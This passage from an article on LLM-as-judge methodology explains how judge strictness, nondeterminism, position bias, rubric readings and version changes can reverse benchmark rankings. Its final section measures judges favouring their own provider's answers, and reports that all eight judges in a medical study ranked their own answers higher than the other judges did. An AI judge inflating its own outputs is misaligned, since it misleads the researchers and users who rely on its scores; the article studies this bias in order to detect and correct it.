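A rank correlation of 0.996 is also easier to reach when most of the candidates are far apart, as they are on this leaderboard, which runs from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-5.4 Pro. The choice of judge still matters for candidates with similar scores. After the correction, a single judge's estimate of a candidate's ability differs from the five-judge estimate by 0.10 to 0.16 on average, while the published 95% intervals are only about ±0.05. The candidates in 11th to 14th place all lie within 0.043 of each other, so one judge cannot rank those four reliably, though it can easily tell them from the candidates ten places below.

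### Checking whether a difference is only strictness

Judges can disagree often about single answers and still agree about candidates. Sunkavalli's data show why, because every judge scored every Brazilian essay three times. That is enough to estimate each part of the model separately, with the individual essay in the role of the candidate:

| Source of variation | Share of the total | Typical size in points |
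|---|---|---|
| Quality of the essay, including its topic | 60.2% | 121 |
| Strictness of the judge | 16.7% | 64 |
| Judge-by-essay interaction | 14.3% | 59 |
| Judge-by-topic interaction | 1.0% | 16 |
| Noise between repeated scores | 7.8% | 43 |

When one judge compares two essays, the judge's strictness (standard deviation 64 points) cancels. The judge-by-essay interaction (standard deviation 59 points) enters twice, once for each essay, and so contributes a standard deviation of about 83 points (59 × √2) to the difference between their scores. That is enough to reverse the order of many pairs of essays.

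Averaging over many answers shrinks the effect of interactions that are unrelated from one answer to the next. If each candidate in a benchmark writes 250 answers, the contribution of such interactions to the gap between two candidates falls from 83 points to about 5 (83 / √250). Averaging does not shrink an interaction that all of a candidate's answers share, for instance because a judge marks down the candidate's usual layout. A researcher checking whether a ranking is safe should therefore look for disagreements that recur across a candidate's answers, since the rate of disagreement on single answers is a poor guide.

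The simplest check is to subtract the panel's average from each judge's score, one candidate at a time. If a judge is merely strict, it scores below the average by the same amount for every candidate. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied this check to a benchmark on hacked servers. A candidate examines a copy of the server's disk, reports what the attacker did and proposes repairs. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro score the reports on 280 checkpoints, with up to three points for detection and two for the repair plan.

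Each pair of judges gave the same score on 72 to 75% of the checkpoints, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.87. GPT-5.4 Pro was the strictest. Wang and colleagues compared each judge with the panel's average on one candidate from each model family and concluded that the judges differed mainly in strictness and did not noticeably favor their own families. The check covers fewer than half of the 23 candidates, so it could miss an interaction between a judge and one of the others.

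They also credit the averaging of three judges with protecting the ranking from strictness, but a single strict judge would leave the ranking intact too, provided that it scored every candidate. A better reason for averaging is that it reduces the effect of any one judge's interactions.

A security expert graded ten candidates' runs on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. The expert's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the judges' and differed by 0.15 points on average, with the judges slightly stricter. This is good evidence that the judges recognise correct detections and repairs. It is weaker evidence that their level of strictness is right, because a second expert might have been stricter or more lenient than the first.

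The subtraction needs scores for several candidates, but Pauli, Panda and colleagues (2026) re-scored only one in *FORCE-Bench*. They compared Microsoft's Finance Agent with general-purpose models on business finance tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the judge. On questions about a company's own accounts, the Finance Agent scored 0.77 for accuracy and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.41. They had Claude Opus 4.6 re-score Haiku's saved answers to find out whether a strict judge had caused this gap.

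GPT-5.2 was stricter in 14 of the 18 combinations of task and quality measure on which the judges differed significantly. But on accuracy, it scored Haiku only 0.037 lower than Opus did. Adding that difference back raises Haiku's score to about 0.45, still far below 0.77.

Opus never scored the Finance Agent, so the 0.037 combines strictness with any difference in how the judges score Haiku in particular. This hardly matters for accuracy, because Opus would have had to score the Finance Agent about 0.32 lower than GPT-5.2 did to close the gap. That is implausible when both judges compare the answers with the same accounting records.

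The Finance Agent's lead on clarity is less certain. It scored 0.09 higher than GPT-5.5, and the two judges differed by 0.10 to 0.13 on Haiku's answers. The lead stands if one judge is equally stricter with every candidate, but it could disappear if GPT-5.2 is harsher on general-purpose models than on the Finance Agent. Pauli and colleagues conclude that the ranking of providers is robust to the choice of judge, but their rank correlations compare different answers from a single candidate. Re-scoring all four candidates would have tested the ranking of providers.

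Another option is to base the conclusion on rankings from the start. A judge's strictness shifts all the candidates' scores together without changing their ranks, so any change in rank after re-scoring must come from interaction, noise or one of the exceptions described below. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same concept, such as bias or reasoning, rank the models similarly. They reduced their main findings to nine statistics and stated what value of each would count as support.

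One study used Qwen3-30B as its default judge. The researchers replaced its verdicts on four benchmarks with those of Llama 3.3 70B and recalculated all the results. Before the swap, they confirmed that their code reproduced the original scores exactly, which rules out a programming difference as the cause of any change. All nine findings held, and no statistic moved by more than 0.06. For example, models that score well on refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on tests of unnecessary refusal, and that correlation went from −0.42 to −0.48.

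Nine out of nine overstates the evidence, though, because at least four of the statistics use none of the four re-scored benchmarks and so could not have changed. Five other benchmarks kept their own specialised judges. The re-score is convincing for the findings about refusal, which depend directly on the new verdicts, but it adds no evidence for others, such as the finding that a well-known bias test behaves more like a reasoning test.

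### When strictness does change the direction

A judge's strictness cancels out of a comparison only if the same judge scores both sides, its strictness shifts both sides by the same amount, and the conclusion depends on the size of the scores. Several common practices break one of these conditions.

When a pass mark turns scores into pass or fail, a small change in a judge's strictness can flip many results at once. Suppose candidate A scores 70 on every item, while candidate B scores 90 on half the items and 40 on the rest. With a pass mark of 65, A passes every item and B passes half. A judge that is ten points stricter gives A 60 on every item and B either 80 or 30, so A passes nothing and B still passes half. A's average is five points higher than B's with both judges, but the stricter judge reverses which candidate has the higher pass rate.

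The same thing can happen in a benchmark with mandatory criteria, such as KWBench. Reporting average scores next to the pass rates, or pass rates at several thresholds, shows whether a result depends on the passing threshold.

A judge's strictness has serious consequences when a pass mark decides something about a person. With a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian essays, 56% of all essays passed on the human scores but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. Calibration on human-rated essays cut that share to 10%. On one set of English essays, the share that a human rater passed and a judge failed ranged from 11% to 86%, depending on the judge. With a second human rater in place of the judge, the share was 4%.

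A lenient judge can reverse the direction of an effect when its scores reach the top of the scale. Suppose scores are capped at 100. Candidate A scores 80 on every item, and candidate B scores 100 on half the items and 70 on the rest, so B leads by 85 to 80. A judge that is 20 points more lenient gives A 100 on every item. It gives B 100 on the first half, because it can't go higher, and 90 on the rest, for an average of 95. A now leads by five points, although the judge applied the same leniency to both.

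More often, a ceiling hides a difference. In Pauli and colleagues' re-score, GPT-5.2 gave all 25 business reports the same score for citations, so that measure could not distinguish a good report from a bad one. For citations in answers about public companies, both judges' averages were close to 0.99 and their rank correlation was −0.06. The low correlation mostly reflects how few answers fell below the maximum, rather than the serious disagreement it would normally suggest.

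A judge's strictness can change the size of the gap between two candidates well before any score reaches the ceiling. In the model that Patel and colleagues use, strictness is constant on the logit scale, so its effect in percentage points varies. If a neutral judge would give one candidate 50% and another 90% on a problem, Gemini 3 Flash's leniency raises these scores to 64% and 94%, a gap of 30 points. Claude Haiku 4.5's strictness lowers them to 37% and 84%, a gap of 47 points. Both judges rank the candidates in the same order, but anyone comparing the two gaps might think the judges disagree about the candidates.

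A judge's strictness can also depend on the quality of the work. On the Brazilian essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points higher than the human markers did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Part of this pattern comes from errors in the human scores. For example, some essays land in the top fifth because a human marker was too generous, and any other marker would tend to score them lower.

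Sunkavalli removed this problem on the English essays by using one human rater's scores to sort the essays and the other's to measure the judges' strictness. The judges still narrowed the gap between good and bad essays on two of the four sets. They showed no such pattern on the third set and widened the gap on the fourth. A judge that compresses the scale this way will understate the benefit of a better prompt, so judges may agree that a prompt helps but disagree widely about how much.

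If different judges score different candidates, differences in the judges' strictness directly affect the comparison. In the invented table, if Q scores candidate A while R scores B and C, the scores are 64, 70 and 67, so A comes last even though every judge ranks it first.

This can happen when somebody adds a new model to an old leaderboard using whichever judge is available. Claude Opus 4.6 at its high reasoning setting ranks 11th on Patel and colleagues' leaderboard. Without the correction for leniency, it would rise to about 6th in a new run scored only by Gemini 3 Flash and fall to about 16th in one scored only by Claude Haiku 4.5. These estimates assume that the other candidates keep their places on the corrected scale.

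A rule meant to prevent bias can cause the same problem. Suppose the researcher drops each judge's scores for its own provider's candidate and averages the rest. In the invented table, A then averages 69 from Q and R, and B averages 69 from P and R. The candidates tie, although R, the only outside judge for both, scores A four points higher. They tie because the strict judge Q's scores count toward A's average but not B's.

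When a ranking changes after such an exclusion, as the medical ranking in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* did, strictness may therefore explain part of the change. Comparing each pair of candidates using only judges that are outside judges for both avoids this problem. Unreadable verdicts and refusals can skew the averages in the same way if they remove a strict judge's verdicts for some candidates but not others.

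Replacing a judge with a newer version between two runs has the same effect as using different judges for different candidates. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays. A positive number means the newer model is more lenient.

| Older judge | Newer judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
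| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance could explain. They also follow no pattern that would predict the next one, since the Sonnet models first became more lenient and then much stricter. Suppose last year's candidate scored 700 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and this year's candidate is truly 100 points better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would give the new candidate about 667, so a real improvement would look like a decline.

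A small fixed set of saved answers is enough to catch most of these shifts. Sunkavalli calculated that scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change between the Opus models would take about 100 essays. If the check shows a shift, the safest repair is to re-score last year's saved answers with the new version, so that the same version scores both sides of the comparison.

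## Working out why judges disagree

When one judge prefers candidate A and another prefers B, the cause can be anything from random verdicts to a real difference in what the judges reward. It is best to check the simple causes first, because a researcher who starts by suspecting that a judge favours its own provider may end up explaining a reversal that would have disappeared in a second run.

### The judge contradicts itself

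A judge can give different verdicts on the same answers from one run to the next. Rerunning it on a sample of the saved answers shows how often this happens. Setting the temperature to zero, the least random setting, does not prevent it, probably because of small numerical differences in how a provider's servers process requests.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges each score the same saved answers ten times at temperature zero. The answers came from ten candidates on three benchmarks. In two of these, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. The table gives the chance that two runs give different results for the same comparison.

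| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Verdicts changed on a minority of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and two runs disagreed about 40% of the time on those. The true rates may be higher than those in the table, because Ayyagari did not stop the cloud platform from returning stored replies. Stored replies might also explain some of Haiku's consistency.

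Most of this noise averages out over hundreds of prompts. Gemini's top five contained the same models in all ten runs. Sonnet 4.5 was less steady, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs. Models with similar scores can swap places even with a fairly steady judge. On AlpacaEval 2, Gemini ranked Llama 4 Maverick above Llama 3.3 70B in six runs and below it in four.

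Ayyagari then estimated the noise floor, which is the number of neighbouring pairs in the ranking that the benchmark cannot tell apart. The method resamples the prompts at random thousands of times, each time taking one judge run per prompt and recalculating the ranking. A pair counts as indistinguishable if its order holds in fewer than 95% of the samples. On Arena-Hard with Gemini as judge, six of the nine pairs were indistinguishable. Varying only the prompts also gave six, while varying only the judge's runs gave three. Most of the noise floor therefore comes from the limited number of prompts. Repeat runs show whether a judge is erratic, but they cannot settle the order of a pair when there are too few prompts to separate it.

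### The verdict follows the order of the answers

To test whether a judge prefers the first or second position, evaluators can ask it to compare each pair in both orders and count how often it names a different winner. Repeat runs in the same order cannot reveal this preference. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs for the panel of four judges and in 78.8% for Gemma 2.

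Random error alone cannot produce a rate that high. Suppose a judge ignores the order and picks candidate A with probability p each time it sees the pair. Its two verdicts differ if it picks A and then B, which has probability p(1 − p), or B and then A, which has the same probability. Together:

chance of a reversal = 2p(1 − p) = ½ − 2(p − ½)²

The squared term is never negative, so the chance cannot exceed 50%. It reaches 50% only when p is ½, which makes the judge's choice a coin toss. The average chance over a benchmark that mixes easy and hard pairs is also at most 50%, because the chance for each pair is at most 50%.

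Ties raise the ceiling. Ayyagari points out that the ceiling is two thirds when a win, a loss and a tie are equally likely. But the panel's judges declared ties in only 3.4% of cases, so the ceiling was only about 53%.

A judge with a reversal rate below 50% may still be influenced by the order of the answers. Checking which position wins the reversed pairs is a more sensitive test. If the reversals come from random error, the answer shown first should win both verdicts in half of these pairs, and the answer shown second should win both in the other half. In the same study, the judges picked the first answer 77.8% of the time. Each pair without a reversal gives one vote to each position, so these pairs, 44.6% of the total, account for 22.3 points of that figure. The remaining 55.5 points almost exactly match the 55.4% of pairs that reversed, so the judges must have chosen whichever answer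 came first in nearly all of them.

Averaging the two orders removes this advantage but turns every pair whose verdict changes with the order into a tie. Suppose A wins 70% of the pairs the judge decides consistently. If 55.4% of all pairs are ties, each counted as half a win, A's overall win rate falls to 59%. Such a judge may appear to disagree with a more consistent one about the size of A's lead only because most of its verdicts became ties.

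### The candidates are nearly tied

If two candidates are almost equally good, a trivial difference between judges can reverse their order. When two neighbours in the ranking swap places, the confidence interval for the difference between their scores on the same items shows whether they are too close to separate.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, know when not to act. Each of the 263 items is a pair of nearly identical tasks. The agent should carry out one, but the other contains a problem, such as a missing booking code or contradictory instructions, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes an item only if it handles both tasks correctly. A script checks which actions the agent took, and GPT-5.4 judges whether the agent's final message amounts to abstaining.

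The top two of the 17 candidates were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Re-scoring with two more judges gave these pass rates:

| Judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.4% | 59.1% | +0.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.1% | 58.8% | −3.7 |
| GLM-5 | 64.2% | 61.2% | +3.0 |

With GPT-5.4 as judge, Gemini alone passed 35 items and Opus alone passed 36. If the two models are equally good, those 71 items should split like coin tosses, and chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the split reached about 45 to 26. The 95% interval for Gemini's lead runs from −7.2 to +5.5 points. Counting runs that ended without a usable answer as failures changes the order, putting Opus ahead by 58.2% to 57.4%.

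The near-tie explains why such a small shift reversed the order, but not why Haiku took 4.3 points off Gemini's score and only 0.3 off the score of Opus, which comes from Haiku's own provider. Subtracting one judge's scores from the other's, item by item, would show whether that difference is larger than chance would produce.

Human labels give some reason to trust Haiku less. Three of the researchers labelled 200 responses, and GPT-5.4 disagreed with their majority on four. Three people from outside the team labelled another 80, and GPT-5.4 disagreed with their majority on two. Over both rounds, GPT-5.4 matched the human majority on 97.1% of responses, GLM-5 on 94.2% and Haiku on 87.7%. But a more accurate judge would still not settle which of the two candidates ranks higher, because the items barely distinguish them.

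Judges can also agree on a lead that is too small to trust. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents JAMN Bot, a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams, and compares seven models on 43 questions. GPT-5.4 scored the answers from 0 to 2 and ranked itself first, with 1.833 against 1.766 for Llama 3.3 70B. Two outside judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B, also ranked GPT-5.4 first, but by only 0.03 to 0.04 points.

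GPT-5.4's lead of 0.067 is smaller than the study's estimate of sampling noise, about 0.08. Farinas and colleagues got that estimate by generating one small model's answers repeatedly at 11 temperatures and measuring how much its average scores varied. The threshold is rough because it comes from a single model and leaves out the variation from using different questions. Two pairs of neighbours further down the ranking changed places between judges, and GPT-5.4 had scored the models in each pair about 0.02 apart. The researchers conclude that they can neither confirm nor rule out that GPT-5.4 favours itself. All three judges scored answers to the same 43 questions, so their agreement is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 would lead on 43 new ones.

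### The judge barely separates the candidates

A weak judge may identify a terrible answer and an excellent one but miss most of the differences in between. Suppose a good judge scores five candidates 40, 60, 62, 64 and 85. A judge whose scores reflect only half of each difference might give them 65, 75, 76, 77 and 87.5. If it also adds two points for one candidate's layout, those points can reorder the middle three but cannot change which candidate comes first or last.

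*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used judge models to score 32 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, on 120 office tasks taken from real work at a company. Less capable judges tended to give higher scores. Capable judges agreed on which systems were strong and which were weak, but they ranked the systems in the middle differently, and they differed more on slides, web pages and other visual work than on text.

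Agreement between two judges does not rule out this problem. On visual work, GPT-5.4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with those of the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but human scores for 24 of the visual outputs had a correlation of −0.26 with Sonnet's. With so few outputs, the true correlation could be slightly positive, but it is unlikely to be close to the 0.79 between Sonnet's scores and human scores on 24 text outputs. The two judges may have been responding to the same features of a slide, and those features may matter little to the people who use it.

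In *MedConclusion* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the candidates read a biomedical abstract without its conclusion and write one. The judge then compares the result with the original conclusion on five measures. GPT-5.4-mini was the main judge, and Gemini 3 Flash re-scored three leading candidates, GPT-5.4 and two Google models. GPT-5.4 came first on all five measures with both judges. Since it beat Google's models even with a Google judge, a preference for OpenAI's models is an unlikely explanation.

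The scores and the order below first place were less stable. When Gemini 3 Flash judged, GPT-5.4's score for not contradicting the original rose from 84.6 to 97.5, and the gap between the best and worst of the three candidates on that measure shrank from 2.9 points to 0.9. On three of the five measures, Gemini 3 Flash as judge moved itself from third place to second, above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its lead on the measure of contradictions was a negligible 0.04 points, but on writing style it went from 0.3 points behind to 1.6 ahead. Close scores make such swaps easier, though a judge's preference for its own answers could also cause them.

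One way to test whether a judge can tell candidates apart is to deliberately damage some good answers, for example by deleting a required fact, and see whether their scores fall. If the scores hardly change, the judge's verdict on two similar candidates deserves little weight.

### The judges read the rubric differently

Two capable and consistent judges can still interpret the same wording differently. When they do, they typically disagree repeatedly on certain criteria, and mostly in the same direction. Average scores may not show this, so the only reliable way to check is to read the disputed items.

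*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges of the same conversations with shopping assistants. Their scores for correct tool use averaged 0.742 and 0.740, with a correlation of 0.92. They differed more on whether the assistant had invented facts, where GPT-5.4's scores were 0.052 lower on average. They also disagreed more than their averages suggested about which conversations contained unnecessary or missing questions.

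The researchers then read several of the conversations with the largest disagreements. GPT-5.4 deducted more points for unsupported claims about a product, and for steering the customer elsewhere in tests where the assistant was supposed to refuse. Sonnet 4.5 was harsher in some cases about clarifying questions and helpfulness. Both interpretations may be reasonable, and the study has no human labels to show which is closer to what a customer would want. Judges also interpret other vague terms differently. For example, Claude and GPT-5 graders have differed on what "even-handedness" means in political answers.

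A researcher can sort the items by how much the judges disagree, hide the candidates' names, and read the top 30 or so with both judges' explanations. The researcher should also read a few items on which the judges agree, since both may have misread the rubric in the same way. Once the cause is clear, the researcher can rewrite the criterion and have every judge score every answer again.

When Liu and colleagues were developing their rubric, their judge at first did not count an agent as abstaining if it completed the safe parts of a task and refused the dangerous step. After reading the judge's verdicts, they repaired the rubric by adding a rule that this counts as abstaining. Researchers should settle such questions according to the benchmark's purpose. A researcher who knows which interpretation helps which candidate should leave the choice to someone who doesn't.

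### A reversal remains

Some reversals remain after all these checks. Ayyagari listed 15 expected orderings, such as a company's flagship model beating its budget model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 12 of them held in all ten runs, but only eight held in every run with every judge. In three of the other seven, the judges disagreed on the winner. The table shows how many of the ten runs produced the expected ordering for each judge.

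| Expected order | Gemini as judge | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 above Opus 4.1 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash above Flash-Lite | 10 | 0 | 9 | not run |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3 235B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three rows need different interpretations. In the first, the Claude judges could not decide between the two Opus models, so one judge had a firm preference and three were undecided. In the second, Haiku firmly preferred Flash-Lite, but that preference disappeared under one of two corrections for answer length.

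The third row is a real reversal, at least on these answers. All three Claude judges put Qwen3 235B ahead in every run, and the only judge to prefer Gemini 2.5 Pro was that model itself. This looks like self-preference, but a length limit had cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and the judges may have differed in how they treated unfinished answers. Regenerating those answers without the limit and re-scoring them would help separate the two explanations.

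Changing the judge can also reverse one of a study's conclusions but not another. *ProactBench* (2026) tests whether assistants offer useful help beyond what the user asked for. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B came first with both outside judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. On a narrower measure called Recovery, GPT-5.5 came first with all three judges. The re-score covered only 50 dialogues, so the overall reversal still needs an uncertainty interval. Even so, the claim that GPT-5.5 is best on Recovery is much safer than the claim that it is best overall.

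### What each pattern permits

The table applies when all the judges scored the same answers and the researcher has an interval for A's lead over B from each judge's scores. An interval is clear if it excludes zero.

| Pattern | Strongest sentence it permits |
|---|---|
| A leads with every judge, and every interval is clear | "A scores higher than B on this benchmark with every judge we tried." |
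| A leads with every judge, but by very different amounts | "A scores higher than B, by between 1 and 10 points depending on the judge." |
| A clearly leads with most judges, and one interval includes zero | "Judges P and R put A ahead. Judge Q's scores do not settle the order." |
| A clearly leads with some judges, and B clearly leads with another | "The order depends on the judge: P and R put A ahead, and Q puts B ahead." |

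When judges differ only in how high they score, a study can report the order of the models or the gap between them, but not the level of their scores. In *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark about ambiguous shop policies, three judges ranked four models' conversations in the same order of quality, but the judges' average scores were 3.10, 3.20 and 4.17 out of 5. The study can report the order, but the claim that the models average about 3 out of 5 would be true for only two of the judges.

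Two judges can produce the same ranking but differ on the size of a lead. *User as Code* (2026), which proposes a way for assistants to store facts about a user, re-scored every answer from seven systems with Claude Opus 4.7. The ranking on both benchmarks was the same as with the original Gemini judge, so the paper's ranking claim stands. But the proposed system's lead over the lower-ranked systems grew, so the size of its lead is best given as a range.

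When judges clearly contradict each other, averaging their results hides the contradiction, which is the most important finding. Suppose A leads by six points with two judges and trails by six with a third, and all three intervals exclude zero. The average is a two-point lead for A, which matches none of the three results. Adding another judge that resembles the third would bring the average to zero without any change in the candidates. The three leads in the AGENTABSTAIN table, +0.3, −3.7 and +3.0, also average almost zero. A near-tie is the right conclusion there, but the average alone would hide that Haiku and GLM-5 moved the result in opposite directions. A majority vote has the same weakness, because its outcome also depends on which judges are included.

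Choosing one judge after seeing the results is worse, because it lets the researcher choose the conclusion. If A and B are equally good and three judges err independently, the chance that at least one puts A ahead is 1 − (½)³, or 87.5%. Real judges share some of their errors, which lowers the figure, but the researcher will still find a favourable judge far too often. The choice is also easy to defend, since every judge has some flaw that could justify leaving it out.

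A researcher can legitimately prefer the judge that agrees best with people if they fixed that rule beforehand. *Evaluating Agent Skills for Version-Specific Plugin Migration* (2026) made that kind of commitment by setting out its protocol and analysis plan before any of the new verdicts existed. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 then re-scored all 64 reports, and the paper recalculated the main effect with each judge separately and with the average of the two.

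## Measuring whether a judge favours its own provider

If a reversal remains after the simpler checks, a judge may be favouring its own provider's candidate. Counting how often each judge ranks its own provider's candidate first is not enough to show this, because the count also rises when that candidate is the best. The invented scores used earlier to explain strictness illustrate the problem. Judges P, Q and R come from the providers of candidates A, B and C respectively, and bold marks each judge's score for its own provider's candidate.

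| Judge | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | **78** | 68 | 62 |
| Q | 64 | **63** | 54 |
| R | 74 | 70 | **67** |

A judge's ranking of its own provider's candidate doesn't by itself show whether the judge is biased. Judge P ranks its own provider's candidate, A, first, but Q and R also rank A first, so P's ranking could be fair. Q ranks its own provider's candidate second, and R ranks its own, C, last. R could still be adding points to C, because C's answers may be weak enough to come last anyway.

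### Holding the answer fixed and changing the judge

A better test compares the scores that different judges give the same answer, so that the answer's quality doesn't affect the comparison. P gives A 78 points, while Q and R give it 64 and 74. P's score is 9 points higher than the other two judges' average of 69.

Part of that difference may be general leniency. We can measure this by comparing P's scores for B and C with those of the other judge that doesn't share the candidate's provider. P scores B 2 points lower than R does, and C 8 points higher than Q does. The average of −2 and +8 is 3, so P is generally 3 points more lenient than the other two judges. That leaves an excess of 9 − 3 = 6 points for A.

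The same calculation for all three judges gives:

| Judge | Score for own provider's candidate, relative to the other judges | General leniency | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | +9 | +3 | +6 |
| Q | −6 | −9 | +3 |
| R | +9 | +6 | +3 |

All three judges favour their own provider's candidate. Q's preference is the easiest to miss because Q scores B, its own provider's candidate, 6 points lower than the other judges do. But Q scores the other candidates 9 points lower, so it still favours B by 3 points. A judge's leniency has to be measured only on other providers' candidates, because including its own provider's candidate would count part of the preference as leniency.

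In a real study, the researcher calculates the excess for each item, averages it, and resamples the items to get an interval. The method needs a neutral candidate such as C, which comes from neither judge's provider. With only judges P and Q and candidates A and B, the researcher could calculate that the two preferences add up to 9 points, but not how much each judge contributes.

The outside judges also give the best estimate of the gaps between candidates. R puts A 4 points ahead of B, P puts B 6 points ahead of C, and Q puts A 10 points ahead of C. These gaps add up exactly (4 + 6 = 10). In real data they will add up only roughly, and a large mismatch would mean the judges also disagree for reasons other than favouring their own provider.

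Judge P alone would put A 10 points ahead of B instead of 4. Averaging all three judges gives a lead of 5 points, because P's 6 extra points for A and Q's 3 extra points for B partly cancel, and the average divides the remaining 3 points by three. A balanced panel therefore reduces the effect of self-preference on a comparison, but removes it only if both judges favour their own candidates equally.

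An excess may reflect a real strength in A that P detects and Q and R miss. Comparing judges with each other cannot rule this out for any single judge.

### Eight models judging the same medical answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) applied this comparison to medical advice. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted to the OpenEvidence platform. The same eight models then judged the answers. For each question, a judge received all eight answers without names and in random order. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked the answers from first to eighth without ties.

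Their main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average rank an answer gets from the other seven judges minus the rank it gets from the model that wrote it. If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and its own model places it third, the bias is +2 positions. A judge's strictness cannot affect this measure, because every judge assigns the same eight ranks.

On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, with a 95% interval of 1.18 to 1.26. Correcting for presentation order did not change this figure. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 0.32 to 2.94 positions. The effect persisted when the judges saw the models' names or worked without the rubric.

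The study also reports Answer Score Bias, which makes the same comparison with the rubric scores, and Own-Answer Win Rate, the share of competing answers that a judge ranks below its own. The last column gives each model's average rank from all eight judges, as a guide to the quality of its answers.

| Judge | Rank bias (positions) | Score bias (0–5 scale) | Own-answer win rate | Average rank as a candidate |
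|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% | 4.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% | 3.37 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% | 3.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% | 1.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% | 6.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% | 4.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% | 4.39 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | +0.00 | 18.8% | 6.99 |

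The three measures disagree because only the first corrects for both answer quality and judge strictness. The win rate ignores the other judges' opinions, so it mostly reflects answer quality. Claude Opus 5 ranks its own answers above 99.4% of the competition, but the other judges also rate them best. Qwen 3.8 27B's own answers win only 18.8% of its comparisons because they are the weakest, yet it still ranks them higher than the other judges do.

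The score bias controls for the quality of the answers but not for the strictness of the judge. GPT-5.6 Terra scores its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges do, but still ranks them above 93.7% of competing answers. It is probably a strict judge that marks the other answers down even further, like judge Q in the invented table.

The rank bias also has a weakness, because an answer near the top has little room to rise. The figures in the table imply that the other seven judges place Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, so its rank bias could not be much more than one position. Its 0.97 is almost the maximum, so it does not show that Claude Opus 5 is less biased than GPT-5.6 Sol.

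The other judges rank Sol's answers about 4.7th on average, while Sol ranks them 1.7th, so using Sol as a benchmark's only judge would move Sol from the middle of the field to near the top. Ansari and colleagues cite a review which found that OpenAI's models are the most often used judges in medical benchmarks.

The study has no doctors' ratings yet, so one of these judges might be right about its own answers and the other seven wrong, but that cannot be true of all eight. In any ranking of eight answers, the average place is 4.5 and the average win rate is 50%. The judges' win rates for their own answers average 65.2%, which corresponds to an average place of 3.4. The judges therefore placed their own answers about 1.1 places too high on average, whichever answers are really best. The gap of 1.22 places between an answer's own judge and the other judges is slightly larger because each judge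 that moves its own answer up also pushes the others down.

Ansari and colleagues repeated the test with 200 simulated consultations, in which each model played the doctor and a model from outside the study played the patient. The judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, about half as large as for single answers. It did not clearly depend on the length of the conversation.

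The consultations also show how much quality can distort the win rate. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked first of the eight models after two turns and last after eight, and the win rate it gave its own conversations fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. Its rank bias stayed positive throughout, at 0.62 positions after two turns and 0.41 after eight, although the win rate alone would make it seem that its self-preference had vanished.

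For the single answers, the bias varied much less between medical specialties than between judges. It ranged from 0.91 positions in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, and a test that shuffled the specialty labels showed that this variation was no greater than expected by chance.

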